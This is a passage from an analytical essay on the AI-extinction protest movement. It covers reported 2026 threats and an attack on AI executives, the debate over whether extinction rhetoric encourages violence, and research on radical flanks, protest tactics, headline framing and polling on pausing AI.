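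- **Anthropic's lobby, 15 April.** A man followed an employee into the building and told a guard that someone was going to kill a senior executive and that he had come to give a warning. He was not arrested, and nobody was hurt.
- **A threat to Anthropic staff, also in April.** A man who had applied for a job there under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children, as punishment for what he described as a theft.

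Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report the last two in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. They also saw records of several more threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Only Kirchner and Moreno-Gama had clear links to the campaign against extinction from AI.

PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack on Altman's home and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had used their public forums. He posted 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord chat server over about two years. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. He asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting when someone answered with a firm yes.

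The moderators kept calls for violence off their forums, as outsiders might reasonably ask of them, but that could not change what he believed or reveal what he was planning.

PauseAI also warned that people with no peaceful way to act on their fears might act alone. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought nonviolent organising was now more important because it gives people something else to do. This is plausible, and organising may have restrained others nobody has heard of. But Kirchner was among the most active people in nonviolent protest against AI, and he reportedly lost faith in it because progress was slow.

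### Whether talk of extinction invites violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and longtime critic of the movement, argued after Kirchner's disappearance that belief in imminent doom can radicalise vulnerable people. In her view, set out in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, young and anxious followers who hear that everyone is about to die may decide for themselves that normal limits no longer apply, even if no one has called for violence. She later told Fortune that Elmore had never called for it.

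Her best evidence is Kirchner's statement in an October 2024 podcast that a criminal record doesn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". He was defending blockades, but someone could use the same reasoning to defend much worse acts.

Weiss-Blatt's examples, however, include three different kinds of statement. The first is that AI may kill everyone. The second is that particular people are guilty of a crime, as when Kirchner wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. The third is that such people deserve to die. Reichstadter came close to this in September 2024 when he wrote that many AI developers "would have a bullet put through their head" if others treated them with precautions proportionate to the danger. A campaigner can say the first without the other two, and Stop AI's present leaders say they wish no harm to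 anyone who develops superintelligence. Miller's proposal to stigmatise lab staff comes much closer to the second kind than to the other two.

*AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, published in the opinion newsletter Dossier, went further than Weiss-Blatt. The writer accepts that the movement's condemnations of violence are sincere but thinks they conflict with its beliefs. The writer argues that if the threat is extinction, and a greater harm justifies a more extreme response, then at some point merely writing articles becomes a failure of duty. The writer says that no prominent figure has answered this argument.

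There is an answer, because the argument leaves out a step. It assumes that violence would make extinction less likely. In symbols, the expected benefit of an act is

(reduction in the chance of extinction) × (how bad extinction would be)

If an attack makes extinction more likely, higher stakes make the attack worse. An attack on one chief executive would leave his company, its chips and its competitors in place, and it would give governments a reason to treat peaceful campaigners as a threat. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, said that nothing hurts a cause more than such violence.

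He also called violence immoral even if it worked. This is just as important, because a frightened person who trusts his own predictions can persuade himself that his attack will be the exception. An absolute rule against violence doesn't depend on his predicting the consequences correctly. Leahy and Alfour's ban on lying is the same kind of rule.

Critics often reply that Yudkowsky himself wrote about airstrikes on data centres. He was asking governments to enforce an international agreement, though, which campaigners see as very different from a private attack. *You can't trust violence*, whose writer had phoned AI companies to warn them about Kirchner, says it is hard to imagine a more legitimate use of state force than preventing everyone's death. It adds that the people who say believers ought to be bombing labs are usually not believers themselves. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*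 opens with the libertarian joke that all taxes rest on the threat of a gun, then argues that there are still two importantly different kinds of violence. The distinction is sound, because people can read a law in advance, challenge it in court and vote to repeal it. It will not reassure everybody, since a war over a data centre could kill far more people than any lone attacker.

A warning does not become incitement because a listener reacts to it violently. Under the test the US Supreme Court set in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish a speaker for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Saying "AI may kill everyone" does not come close to meeting that test, though a campaigner can stay within the law and still be careless. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath,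 told Fortune that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups like PauseAI. He advised people to engage with such groups, saying that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after their complaints were ignored.

If talk of extinction is dangerous, the labs' own leaders share the responsibility. After the attack, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* replied that he and other AI chief executives had been describing AI in existential terms for a decade. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, July 2026) argued more broadly that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and are readier to support extreme action. Abrams's examples came from Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic, as well as a documentary. She wanted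 companies that use such language to match it with careful development.

Some experts instead blame the message that disruptive AI is inevitable, which they worry may make people desperate (Combs, 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*). If they are right, a campaigner who says that governments can still stop superintelligence may do less harm than an executive who says that nobody can.

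Many millions of people have heard warnings that AI might cause extinction, and two known cases among them don't show whether the warnings made violence more likely. Mowshowitz pointed out that threats against public figures have increased across American politics, which needs an explanation unrelated to AI. Much of the applause for the attack on Altman also came from outside AI safety groups. Duffy (2026), in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, found people on X calling the attack justified and comparing the attacker to the man accused of killing a health insurance executive, while AI safety groups quickly distanced themselves. Fear of extinction probably helps explain whom Moreno-Gama allegedly chose to attack, but it is much less clear that he would have been harmless without it.

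### What research on other movements has found

Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford University, told Duffy that it is not unusual for a movement like this one to produce a radical flank, a part with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest. Researchers have begun to run experiments on the old question of whether such a flank helps or harms the moderates.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied how radical the other group was but kept the description of the moderates the same. Participants supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying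 property. The moderates looked less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more.

A radical agenda did not have this effect. The experiments therefore don't support the Overton window argument, which leads many campaigners to hope that a loud demand for a moratorium will make a testing bill look reasonable. But readers learned about both groups in a few minutes, so the experiments can't rule out a slower effect over years of public debate.

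Two years earlier, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had reported more discouraging results in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), which described six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its activists did something extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In five of the six, they also supported the cause itself less. They tended to see the extreme actions as immoral and so felt less connection with the activists, largely regardless of their own politics. The researchers called this a dilemma because the same actions can attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

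These findings are compatible, because an extreme group can lose support for itself while making a more moderate group look better. The moderate group benefits only if people can tell the two apart. Participants in the 2022 experiments read clear descriptions of each. Newspaper readers in April 2026 had to distinguish between PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI, whose names are easily confused, and the suspect had posted on the forums of two of them. Elmore complained that people were smearing her organisation by connecting it with the attack. Readers who confuse the groups may blame the moderate ones for the attack instead of thinking better of them.

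Outside the laboratory, Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) used surveys of 1,415 people in Britain from before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study did not randomly assign people to hear about the protest, so something else may have caused both changes. Friends of the Earth was also a household name that had worked for decades, unlike PauseAI.

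Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) used votes rather than survey answers to study protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in counties near nonviolent protests, and newspapers and members of Congress paid more attention to civil rights. When protesters started violence, coverage shifted towards crime and disorder.

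Violent protests do not happen at random, so simply comparing places with and without them could mislead. Wasow therefore used differences in rainfall after the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Rain kept people off the streets in some places, and should have had no direct effect on voting in November. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the election. The range is wide, and the method works only if rainfall was unrelated to anything else that changed people's votes.

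The comparison with AI protests is loose. Nonviolent civil rights protests had the most influence when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters in front of journalists, and nobody has attacked PauseAI's members in this way.

On 28 May 2020, three days after a police officer murdered George Floyd, the political data analyst David Shor summarised the study's findings on Twitter. Critics accused him of using the study to lecture Black protesters. He apologised, and his employer, Civis Analytics, dismissed him within days, though it did not publicly confirm that the post was the reason. Whatever one thinks of his timing, a movement that punishes people for reporting evidence about its tactics will be slower to notice when those tactics fail.

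### An experiment on AI headlines

Critics of the AI safety community often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits.

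Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

Both sides of the dispute over candour can use these results. An advocate who keeps quiet about extinction to avoid drawing attention away from other problems has less reason to do so. An advocate who begins with deepfakes or lost jobs is right that her audience already cares more about them, though the experiments did not test whether such an audience later comes to care about extinction.

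Hoes and Gilardi also measured individuals' worry shortly after they read a few headlines. A person can worry about two things at once, but extinction could still displace other subjects on newspaper front pages and in parliamentary debates, where space and time are limited. The experiments do not settle Abrams's argument either, because people can become more worried about catastrophe without approving of violence.

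### Demands, tactics and tone

People who cite this research in arguments about candour often don't distinguish between how much a campaigner asks for, what she does to get it and how harshly she speaks. A hunger striker can ask politely for a conditional promise, and someone at a lawful rally can scream that lab staff are murderers. ControlAI's staff make an extreme demand, a ban on superintelligence, but they make it politely in ordinary meetings with lawmakers.

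| Study | Varied the demand? | Varied the tactics? | Varied the tone? | About AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Feinberg and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ostarek and colleagues | No | Followed one disruptive campaign | No | No |
| Wasow | No | Compared violent and nonviolent protests | No | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | No | No | No | Yes |

None of these studies tested any of the three on AI. Hoes and Gilardi changed the subject of a headline, which is closest to choosing whether to mention extinction. Nobody in their experiments asked for a moratorium or insulted a lab. The findings on blockades and vandalism therefore have little bearing on Soares's advice to speak plainly. They are more relevant to Stop AI and offer some support for PauseAI's strict rules.

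Researchers could test all three together. They could write eight versions of a news story about an AI protest, in which the protesters want either a testing law or a complete halt, hold either a rally or a blockade, and speak either politely or abusively. Suppose that half of all readers support the protesters and the researchers want to detect a difference of five percentage points. With the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), they would need about 1,570 readers on each side of a comparison:

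2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

About 3,140 readers would be enough to study the separate effects of demand, tactics and tone, because every reader counts towards all three comparisons. A sample of that size is well within reach, as Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than three times as many people. Testing whether, for example, rudeness harms a radical demand more than a moderate one would take several times 3,140 readers.

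### Polls and what they can predict

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with ties to effective altruism, surveyed 2,444 American adults in 2023 and estimated that 51 per cent would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25 per cent would oppose it. Only 9 per cent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty. Many people evidently supported a pause without sharing the campaigners' main reason for it.

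In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for the majority view, and few people will say they want a product before anyone has shown it to be safe. The question also omitted the possible drawbacks of a halt.

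The public has other reasons to dislike AI. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) cites Stanford University figures showing that 73 per cent of experts but only 23 per cent of the public expected AI to have a good effect on jobs. In a Gallup survey of young Americans, the share who felt angry about AI rose from 22 to 31 per cent. An angry public may support restrictions, but it might prefer rules on layoffs or data centres to a treaty on superintelligence.

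The wording of a poll question can also decide the answer. Before Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, supporters published polls that showed large majorities in favour of the bill. The state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, described it in its own poll as a threat to small start-ups and found more people against it than for it.

Even an accurate poll doesn't show how many people would act on their answer. Suppose that out of 1,000 voters, 640 support a ban on superintelligence, 160 oppose it and 200 have no opinion. If 5 per cent of the supporters would change their vote over it, a politician who backs the ban gains 32 votes. If 25 per cent of the opponents would, perhaps because they work in the industry or have invested in it, she loses 40. She has lost eight votes overall by siding with a four-to-one majority, even before the companies spend any money against her. Campaigners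 therefore need to know how strongly people feel as well as what they think. A lawmaker's signature is somewhat better evidence than a survey answer, because she gives it in public.

Public opinion has even less direct influence on companies. A lab has to obey the law and keep its customers, investors and staff, but most people who tell pollsters they want a pause have nothing to withhold from it, though some pay for its products. Rethink Priorities estimated that about half of American adults supported a pause in 2023, yet the labs went on training larger models for three more years before any of their chief executives called for slower progress.
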